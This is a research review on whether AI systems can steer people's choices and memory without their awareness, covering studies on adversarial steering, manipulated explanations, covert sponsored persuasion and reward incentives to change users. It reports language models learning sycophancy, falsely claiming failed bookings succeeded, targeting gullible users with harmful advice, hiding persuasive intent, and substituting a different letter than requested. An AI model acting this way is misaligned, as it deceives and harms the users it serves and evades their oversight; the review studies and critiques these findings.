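| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Said the idea was their own |
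|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own 62.3% of the time, so they were less accurate than random guessing. They were still about 80% confident on average, and more confident people were, if anything, slightly more likely to be wrong. Across the whole test, participants overestimated their accuracy in identifying the source of ideas by roughly 12%.

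Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixing human and AI work is particularly bad for source memory, but the figures also allow a different interpretation. Suppose the answer "my own idea" counts as a hit when it is true and a false alarm when it is not. Then d′, which measures how well people tell their own ideas from the AI's, is z(0.924) − z(0.623), or about 1.1, for sentences that people had written by themselves. For sentences written with AI, it is z(0.640) − z(0.207), or about 1.2. So people were almost equally good at telling the ideas apart in both cases, but they were much more willing to claim an idea when they had written the sentence themselves.

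That would be a sensible strategy if the person who writes a sentence usually had the idea for it. The test encouraged this strategy by showing people the sentence but not the original idea. More than half of the participants said they used clues such as tone, grammar or length to judge the source. These clues may help identify who wrote a sentence, but they are little help in identifying who first thought of its content. Showing participants the words of the original idea might have made their answers more accurate.

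People also unknowingly claim each other's ideas, as participants did in earlier brainstorming research cited by Zindulka and colleagues. Their own experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it does not show that AI makes the problem worse. But chatbots may make it more common, since people can ask for ideas at any time and rewrite the results in their own words, with no colleague to remind them later who suggested what.

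Many of these participants clearly knew an idea came from the AI when they pasted in its text, but later forgot. This makes the study better evidence of lost awareness than most experiments on influence, which seldom establish that people were ever aware of the influence. The loss seems to be ordinary forgetting, helped by rewriting the text. The chatbot supplied the idea but did nothing to conceal its source. The study tested only whether people knew the source of an idea, not whether they agreed with it or acted on it.

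If Maria comes to think the argument about cleaner air was her own, she could still remember using the assistant and that it favoured the toll. But when she asks herself whether the assistant influenced her, she will count the argument as evidence of her own thinking.

### Forgetting the influence itself

The closest known case to real erasure is posthypnotic amnesia, in which people cannot remember something after hypnosis because the hypnotist suggested that they would forget it. In the Harvard Group Scale, a standard test of how responsive people are to hypnosis, the hypnotist tells people that they will touch their left ankle when they hear a tapping noise, but will forget being told this. They are to remember it only when they hear the phrase "Now you can remember everything."

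Someone who touches her ankle without knowing why is acting on an influence she knew about a few minutes earlier. The memory returns when she hears the phrase, which shows that she had taken in the instruction and that the memory was still there. "Erasure" therefore describes what she experiences better than what has happened in her brain.

Hypnosis can also make people forget where they learned a fact that they still remember. In the 1960s Frederick Evans and a colleague taught hypnotised people obscure facts, such as the colour an amethyst turns when heated. Afterwards, some could answer the question but could not remember where they had learned the answer. People whom Evans had asked to fake being hypnotised did not do this, perhaps because it did not occur to them that someone who had forgotten learning a fact could still know it.

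In 2008 Avi Mendelsohn, Yadin Dudai and colleagues showed people a 45-minute film and, a week later, hypnotised them and suggested that they would forget it. Responsive people then did worse on questions about the film, but not on questions about the circumstances in which they had watched it. After the signal to remember, they did about as well as everyone else.

Some people who seem to forget things after hypnosis may remember more than they report. William Coe and a colleague told people that a lie detector would reveal whether they were hiding memories. Many of those who felt some control over their forgetting then remembered more, while those who felt no control mostly did not. Posthypnotic amnesia is therefore probably partly a decision not to try to remember, or not to say what one remembers. But such a decision less easily explains why some people knew an answer without knowing its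 source, or why some still failed to remember when attached to the lie detector.

Hypnotic amnesia has severe limits. Only about one person in ten is highly responsive to hypnosis, and not all of those people develop amnesia. The amnesia often fades as people keep trying to remember, even without the signal to end it. People also have to agree to the hypnosis, concentrate on the hypnotist's words and be willing to follow the suggestions. Anyone who used this method to hide an influence, with or without an AI, would first have to tell the person exactly what to forget.

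## Can a machine learn to predict and steer a person's choices?

Unlike hypnosis, a system that decides what people see next doesn't need a willing subject, and it can learn from records of behaviour how people tend to react. Participants in the Newcomb experiments only believed that an AI had predicted their choices, but other researchers have built models that do predict choices and used them to steer people towards a target.

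### Practising on an imitation of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for predicting and steering people's choices. Training a steering system directly on people would take far too many participants, so they first trained a neural network on records of people doing a task in the ordinary way, until it could predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. In the second stage, this network stood in for a human while they trained another system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and comes to favour those that bring a reward. The adversary controlled the network's inputs and received a reward whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

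In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to make people prefer a target square that the researchers had picked in advance, but it also had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

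The adversary did this by timing the rewards. In simulations, it rewarded the target several times in a row at the start. Once the stand-in had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the stand-in was unlikely to find them. A player with a 90% chance of choosing the target on each trial that carries a reward would collect about 22 or 23 of the target's 25 rewards, but only two or three of the other square's. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and finding no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

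If people would otherwise have divided their choices equally, the steering caused at least two in every seven choices of the target. The equal split is an assumption, because no group in this test received the same number of rewards at random times. The adversary was less effective against real people than against the stand-in, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. Its success also depended on having a good imitation of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, without human data, got the human stand-in to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

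A participant who was asked why she kept choosing the left square could truthfully say that it had rewarded her more often, and that would probably be her real reason. But she wouldn't know that a system had timed the rewards to give her that reason.

The second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar if they saw a common shape and hold back if they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared, and it received no information about how each person was doing. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not stay alert. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

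The comparison is less reliable than one from a randomised experiment. The people who saw the random order were apparently the 770 whose data had trained the stand-in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which could have removed some of the people the adversary affected most.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, tested on 209 people, had the goal of earning as much as possible. It made large repayments at first to gain the investor's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, tested on 155 people, had the goal of equal earnings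 for both players. The selfish version earned more than a trustee that repaid at random, and the fair version left a smaller gap between the players. Investors could see every repayment, so some who played the selfish version may well have realised that their partner was exploiting them.

Dezfouli and colleagues do not report asking participants in any of the three tasks whether they noticed anything. They describe the adversary using up rewards "without subjects noticing", but the subject in that passage is a neural network in a simulation. The experiments therefore show that a machine can learn to influence people, but not how much of that influence went unnoticed.

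For the task with the two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues used a network of only ten units as the stand-in. They trained it on data from 484 people in earlier work by Dan and Loewenstein (2019). That paper, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition for academics to steer choices in the same task. Teams could use either mathematical models of choice or general psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the mathematical approach was the most successful.

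### Changing the reasons for a recommendation

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied a similar idea to AI advice rather than clicks on coloured squares. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI model gave them a recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had supposedly contributed to it.

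The researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. They then searched for the explanation that, according to the network, was most likely to lead a person to the decision the researchers had chosen. They didn't change the recommendation, and the contributions in the altered explanation still had to add up to support it. The explanation didn't otherwise have to reflect how the AI had reached its recommendation, and the researchers didn't need access to the AI.

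Suppose the AI recommends "under $50,000" for a man, and someone wants people to overestimate men's incomes. The altered explanation can make the case for that recommendation look weak, so that people overrule it. When the AI recommends the same for a woman, the explanation can make the case look strong.

The researchers tried to steer people toward less fair decisions, such as predicting higher incomes for men than for women and more reoffending by Black defendants than by white ones. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the altered explanations, and others saw explanations from two standard methods. The researchers measured unfairness by comparing how often people made each of two kinds of mistake about the two groups. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on one of these measures in the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. The effect in the toxicity task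 was weaker and could more easily have been due to chance.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal, because those who saw altered explanations rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as others rated the standard ones. But the paper doesn't report that participants were asked directly whether anything seemed odd. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone who found a few of them strange might still have given average ratings. The standard explanations may also have looked odd at times. The ratings do suggest that the alterations didn't make people trust the explanations less, and so that any doubts people had gave them little protection.

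The same method could also help people. When the researchers aimed for decisions that were likely to be correct, altered explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Participants also rated these explanations much like the standard ones, so it was impossible to tell from their ratings whether an explanation was helping or misleading them.

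### Image changes that look like noise

If AI systems could steer people with signals too faint to notice, awareness would offer no protection. Computer scientists have known for over a decade that tiny changes to the pixels of an image can make a neural network mistake an elephant for a clock. People see these changes as meaningless noise, if they notice them at all.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether image changes designed to mislead neural networks also influence people. In one experiment, they made two versions of a picture, for example one altered to look more like a cat to neural networks and the other more like a truck. People saw both versions side by side for as long as they liked and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something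 else. With the smallest change, of at most 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they chose the "cat" version 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

In 1,000 such choices, the change would produce about 20 more "cat" answers from people than guessing would, and about 350 more from the network. Larger changes affected people more, but the average shift across all sizes tested was still only about 5 to 7 percentage points. The task was also designed to reveal weak influences, because the two versions were almost identical and people had little else to go on. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes.

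An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with neural networks about images designed to fool the networks. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. The small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found seems real, since it appeared in several experiments with hundreds of people each. They warn that even a weak effect could matter across a large population. But nobody has shown that such changes to images can make a politician look more trustworthy, let alone win votes.

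### How well can AI predict one person?

Steering a population is easier than predicting what each member will do. A system that has learned that most people return to a square after it gives a reward can shift people's choices on average without being able to predict any one person's next choice. To tailor its influence to one person, it would need information about how that person differs from others.

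Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model that predicts human choices, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. It predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared.

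Each model's score was its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. A perfect score is 0. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. This is a clear improvement but leaves a lot of uncertainty about each choice. Centaur also had the advantage of being given the same person's earlier choices in the experiment.

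Its accuracy outside its training data varied. In a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, it scored 0.51, which means it typically gave the choice a person made a probability of 60%. In an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, it scored 1.65, or 19%. If those questions had the usual five answers, that is no better than giving each answer the same probability, although Llama did worse.

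Centaur can also simulate participants by generating choices itself. In one task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever worked last time, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar range. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such results, discusses this match alongside the score of 0.51. These are different achievements, because a model can reproduce the share of planners in a population without being able to tell whether Maria is one of them.

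Critics have mostly questioned Centaur's value as an account of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This matters for psychology but not much for steering, which needs only good predictions. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) raises a more relevant objection, that such models are not really general. A system that steers people pushes them into situations that may be rare in its training data, where its predictions are least reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to avoid this danger.

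Predicting what someone will say in their own words is harder. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, gave AI models the earlier part of an interview and had them predict the person's answer to a later question. The test covered 1,768 questions and 188 people. Another AI model graded each prediction from 0 for a contradiction or an irrelevant answer to 1 for a close match. A score of one third meant the prediction went in broadly the right direction but missed or changed the core content.

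Predictions scored about 0.25 or 0.26 on average when the model had a short written summary of what the person had said, and 0.32 when it had the interview up to that point. In a separate comparison of four AI models, adding the person's background and earlier answers raised the score by only 0.06 to 0.09 over the question alone. A more powerful model might have done better, since the main experiment used a fast one with minimal reasoning. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions twice, so it is unknown how closely a person's second answer would have matched her first. Still, a system with these scores predicts the general direction of someone's views much better than her reasons for them. Qin and colleagues also cite earlier findings that AI-generated survey samples can match overall patterns while understating the differences between people.

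Companies that run large platforms have far more data. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of them from ByteDance, used the same two stages as Dezfouli and colleagues. Li and Xu's team first trained a language model on records from a short-video platform to predict whether a user would like, share, dislike or comment on an item. A smaller model then learned to recommend items by trying out several on the simulated user and keeping to those with the highest predicted rating. The smaller model matched or outperformed much larger ones at picking which item a user had preferred. The researchers tested it only on recorded data, so they didn't show that it could change what real users do.

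Better prediction may not make persuasion much stronger either. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive in short debates when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published much larger experiments the same year, and found that personalisation added little compared with how developers had trained and prompted the model. So personal data probably make AI modestly more persuasive on average, though they could matter more for identifying the few people who are unusually easy to influence.

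### Why changing the user can raise the reward

In all these experiments, somebody chose the target. But a system can also learn to steer people when its developers only want it to please them. Developers often use human feedback to train AI models to produce answers that people rate highly. If a model can also change what people approve of, it can get a higher rating either by giving a better answer or by making the person easier to please.

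Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this mathematically. Let θₜ stand for a person's state of mind at step t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action aₜ depends on that state, and a system that collects ratings as it goes along tries to maximise the total:

total reward = R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

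The system's actions affect later values of θ as well as the rewards. Nothing in the formula favors actions that leave the person's mind unchanged.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates them, so showing him one costs 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total over H steps is

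−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The gain is positive whenever there are more than two steps. Over ten steps, the system gains 800 points by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become. Maximizing points leads to this result even if the system has no hostile intent and no concept of a conspiracy theory.

Judging every step by Bob's original preferences would stop the system from converting him, but if he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, it would keep feeding him theories and not help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. Planning only one step ahead removes the reward for converting Bob, but they show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. The ByteDance recommender has a short horizon. Its training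 compares items for the same user history and counts only the immediate reaction, so it is not rewarded for changing the user's tastes to get better reactions later.

The example with Bob does not say whether he notices the influence. Noticing matters to the system only if it changes the ratings. Suppose that influencing a user raises her rating by g if she doesn't notice and lowers it by c if she does, and that she notices with probability q. The average change in the rating is

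(1 − q)g − qc

which is positive when q is less than g/(g + c). If g is 1 and c is 3, influence pays as long as fewer than a quarter of users notice. Reducing the share who notice from 20% to 5% raises the average gain from 0.2 to 0.8. So when people punish influence that they detect, training can favour influence that is harder to detect. In principle, the same reasoning extends to memory, because a user who has forgotten the influence won't mark the system down for it. Nobody has shown a system learning to make people forget for this reason.

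### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour. The researchers started with a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other AI models played the users and gave Llama's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama on these ratings, collecting new conversations each time.

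Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users asked about politics, the model became more sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering them however extreme their views. When a booking failed, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

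In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use or violence. At first, all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. The researchers then made only some users respond this way, and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even without being told that these users were gullible. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a one in three chance of including none of theirs.

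Safety measures helped only partly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Even without those examples, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to lie about the booking, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. As the calculation about noticing would predict, penalising obvious manipulation made a less obvious kind more rewarding.

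These experiments provide only limited evidence that a model can learn to change people. In the therapy setting, the model gave a single reply, so it could not make anyone susceptible and instead found the users who would already approve of a harmful answer. The conversations about smoking and similar choices are closer to Bob's case, because the model could change what a user did, and the user then rated its later answers more highly. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic, since the simulated users always had a good experience after making the harmful choice. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, where changing a user should raise later ratings the most, the model did not become significantly more harmful. They attribute this to unstable training, but the effect of the longer-term incentive to change users remains untested.

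The researchers had also written the weaknesses into the simulated users. They argue that a small minority of real people probably give feedback in similar ways, which is plausible, but they did not test it. There is some evidence from real people. The researchers describe a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

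*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) extends the concern to harmful behaviour that emerges when language models compete for audiences. It also notes the growing interest in training models on simulated users. A company that trains its model this way may reproduce the conditions Williams and colleagues set up, without knowing which weaknesses its simulated users have.

It is unclear whether a model trained in this way intends to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning before answering, it often expressed a willingness to deceive susceptible users and nearly always justified this as being for their own good. But such reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model arrives at its answer. The simulated users gave the misleading answers a thumbs up, but Williams and colleagues did not measure whether real people would notice what the model was doing.

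## Do people notice when an AI has influenced them?

In the training experiments, simulated users rewarded the manipulative answers, so the results could not show whether real people would have noticed the manipulation. Other researchers have given real people AI systems that favoured one side, then looked for signs that they had noticed. Noticing can mean recognising that the assistant favours one side, or that one's own view or choice has changed. Most of these experiments measure whether people notice the assistant's bias better than whether they notice the change in themselves.

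### A slanted writing assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to some participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad. They could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any.

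Their posts still leaned towards the assistant's side by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had shifted too, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Of the people who wrote alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued that it was.

The researchers asked whether the assistant's suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of the people whose opinion it supported, and 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted, noticed that they were not. If someone is already praising social media and the assistant suggests more praise, she has little reason to suspect that it would have done so whatever she wrote.

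These percentages are less exact than they look. The question asked about balance and reasonableness together, and a person could find one-sided suggestions reasonable. Nobody used a neutral assistant, so we don't know how many people would have called fair suggestions unbalanced, and we can't calculate d′. The division into supported and contradicted users is also uncertain, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier views only at the end. Someone whose view had moved towards the assistant's may have remembered agreeing with it all along, as people did after reading about spanking.

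When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, 34% of users whose views it supported said yes, as did about 20% of those whose views it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that most people were unaware of its effect. But the assistant that praised social media raised the share of favourable survey answers by only ten percentage points, so everyone whose answer it changed could have said yes, and most of those who said no could have been right. Some of those who said no were probably wrong, because the posts changed more than the survey answers and a question with three possible answers misses small shifts, but the figures don't show how many. No one warned these participants about the assistant's slant, whereas researchers did give warnings in autocomplete experiments published in 2026.

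### Choosing a sponsored book

Purchases measure influence more clearly than opinions do, particularly when the seller's promoted products are chosen at random. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book, though the researchers later had to pay them its price instead. Software randomly marked as sponsored one in five of the books each person saw.

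Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. In a third, people were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The last had instructions to persuade people without them noticing.

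| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving sponsored books to the top of the search results had little or no effect, since people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the rate, to 61%. By the same arithmetic as for the essays about the toll, at least 39 of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book did so because of the chatbot. The five models did not differ significantly. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

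After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. A participant who named three books, two of them sponsored, scored 67%. Everyone who said no scored zero. With open persuasion, 22.3% of people said yes and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average score of 17.9%. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% said yes and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. The scores are therefore low mainly because few people reported any bias, and the books named by those who did were usually sponsored.

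Some people report bias even when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. The score for the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first implies that about 10% of its users said yes, and little more than a third of the books they named were sponsored. If we treat those answers as false alarms, d′ is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for concealed persuasion. The true values may be a little higher, because listing sponsored books first is a kind of promotion and some of these users may have noticed it. Even so, users of the concealed persuader reported bias only slightly more often than users whose chatbot wasn't trying to persuade them.

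The results from the group with labels give reason to doubt the question itself. These people had read that the chatbot would promote some books, and labels showed them which ones, yet they scored only 35.1%. Many may have ignored the labels, but Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen them without connecting them with bias in the chatbot. Someone might reasonably think that open advertising is not bias. If the question failed to identify people who could see the labels, it probably also failed to identify some who noticed a sales pitch without labels. A score of 17.9% therefore doesn't mean that more than four in five people were unaware that the chatbot was promoting certain books.

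### Hiding the persuasion made it weaker

When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%. But many of those people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Measured against the search page, concealment roughly halved the chatbot's effect, from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3.

Concealing the persuasion also reduced the number of people the chatbot swayed who reported no bias. If noticing the bias had nothing to do with whether a person was influenced, then out of 100 customers, open persuasion would have swayed about 30 who reported no bias, and concealed persuasion about 16.

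Concealment also didn't make the influence harder to detect relative to its size. Compared with the chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first, open persuasion added 34.4 points to the rate of sponsored choices and 14.3 points to the detection score. Concealed persuasion added 13.8 and 5.9 points. That is about 2.4 points of influence per point of detection for open persuasion and 2.3 for concealed persuasion. These are rough estimates, and a different measure of awareness could give a different ratio, but they suggest that the models concealing their persuasion persuaded less, not more stealthily.

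The conversations fit this explanation. The openly persuasive models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and the concealed models wrote 29 more. The open models also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes much more often than they did other books, and the concealed models did so about half as much. Such differences in wording statistically accounted for more than 90% of the gap in influence between the two versions.

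Both versions also undersold the alternatives, by adding caveats to them or describing them flatly. Conversations in which the model did this more were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. But the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so readers who were easy to persuade may have drawn more of them from the model. Underselling is harder for a reader to notice than excessive praise, because she can't easily tell that a description is duller than a book deserves unless she already knows the book. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often overlook a cause when it is something that didn't happen.

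Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar when they gave a model more tactics. They asked 233 people to consider imaginary purchases or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and the third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

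In the financial problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 59.6% with the one that also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for this last figure). For the personal problems, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The tactics therefore did not detectably increase these rates, but they may have aroused suspicion. Among people who discussed purchases, 28.9% (about 11 of 38) commented on signs of a hidden motive in the assistant with the list, compared with 13.2% (about 5 of 38) for the manipulative assistant without it and nobody for the neutral one. With so few people, the difference between the two manipulative assistants could be due to chance.

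Sabour and colleagues infer that most participants were unaware of the manipulation, partly because 76% to 87% found the manipulative assistants helpful. But people can find an assistant helpful and still notice that it is pushing them. The researchers did not ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, so they counted only people who raised the subject themselves. Their figures for how many people noticed are therefore minimums, as were those from the open question about "anything special" in the choice blindness experiments.

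### Keeping the choice after learning about it

Not noticing an influence seems less harmful if people would have made the same choice had they known about it. Salvi and colleagues tested whether they would by offering each participant a dollar instead of their book, then repeating the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. Before the reveal, the share of people who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences. Afterwards, it fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group.

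Most people who had kept the book therefore still kept it after learning of the promotion. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, but the evidence is thin. Well over half the participants in every group gave up their book for a dollar, though the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40, so few of them had much conviction about their choice. Those who kept the book could not exchange it for another, so a reader who now thought she had been steered away from a better book, but still preferred the one she had to a dollar, would count as standing by her choice.

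She learned from the explanation that the system had promoted her book, but not whether she would have picked it without the promotion, which she would also need to know. With open persuasion, about 63% of the people who chose a sponsored book would not have done so without the promotion, but nobody could tell any of them whether they were part of that 63%.

### Misjudging which source mattered

Shoppers often see an AI summary alongside the customer reviews it summarizes, and may trust one but follow the other. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with 278 people and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it after reading the description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten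 some summaries to turn praise into criticism or the reverse, so the two sources sometimes disagreed.

Both the summaries and the reviews moved people's ratings. Summaries had much more effect when they came first, while reviews had about the same effect in either position. When participants later ranked the sources by helpfulness, they put the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their rating more in about 27% or 28%. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognized reliance.

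The exact ratio is doubtful because the published percentages do not fit together. The paper reports that people wrongly ranked the summary as the stronger influence in 4.8% of cases, which leaves 10.8% in which they ranked it higher correctly. In another 27.8% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had been stronger. Together, the 10.8% and 27.8% imply that the summary was stronger in 38.6% of cases, not 27% or 28%. Ties may account for some of the difference.

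A bigger problem is that helpfulness and influence are different. Suppose a woman rates a camera 3 out of 5, reads a glowing summary, and raises her rating to 5. She then reads four glowing reviews, which can't raise her rating any further, so all the measurable influence came from the summary. But the reviews gave her details and confirmed the summary's claims, so she could sensibly call them more helpful while knowing that the summary had changed her mind.

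Other results from the same study suggest that people were not especially bad at noticing the AI's influence. The more a source had moved someone's rating, the higher they tended to rank it, and the correlation was about as strong for summaries (0.23 to 0.25) as for reviews (0.22). Both correlations are weak, and somewhat lower than those in the tests of 11 common biases.

There is some evidence that AI distorts people's judgement more than other people do. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased. The increase was larger than when people interacted with each other, both because the AI exaggerated the bias and because of how people regard AI. Glickman and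 Sharot also report that participants were often unaware of the influence. This kind of influence can occur without anyone intending it, and people find it hard to notice because the AI pushes them further in a direction they were already leaning.

### A letter that changed the decision

An AI that writes for someone can also change what they do without trying to change what they think. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 people acted out an investment on screen. They wrote a letter with an AI assistant to recruit other investors for a start-up, then learned that the start-up's lead investor had withdrawn $6,000. They all chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement saying why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

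The assistant's replies were scripted. For 60 people it wrote the cancellation letter. For another 60 it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. The whole letter appeared in the chat, and people could send it, ask for changes or not send it. Of the people given the suspension letter, 45 sent it, 7 sent a cancellation after asking for a correction, and 8 sent nothing. Of those given the cancellation letter, 53 sent the cancellation.

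The people who got the wrong letter reported little pressure from the assistant. On a seven-point scale of how much it had questioned their decision, they rated it 2.57 on average, compared with 2.52 in the group that got the right letter. Their ratings of whether it had tried to change their mind were similarly low. Other participants, whose assistant openly questioned the cancellation before writing anything, gave ratings of 4 or more for questioning, and fewer of them sent a letter.

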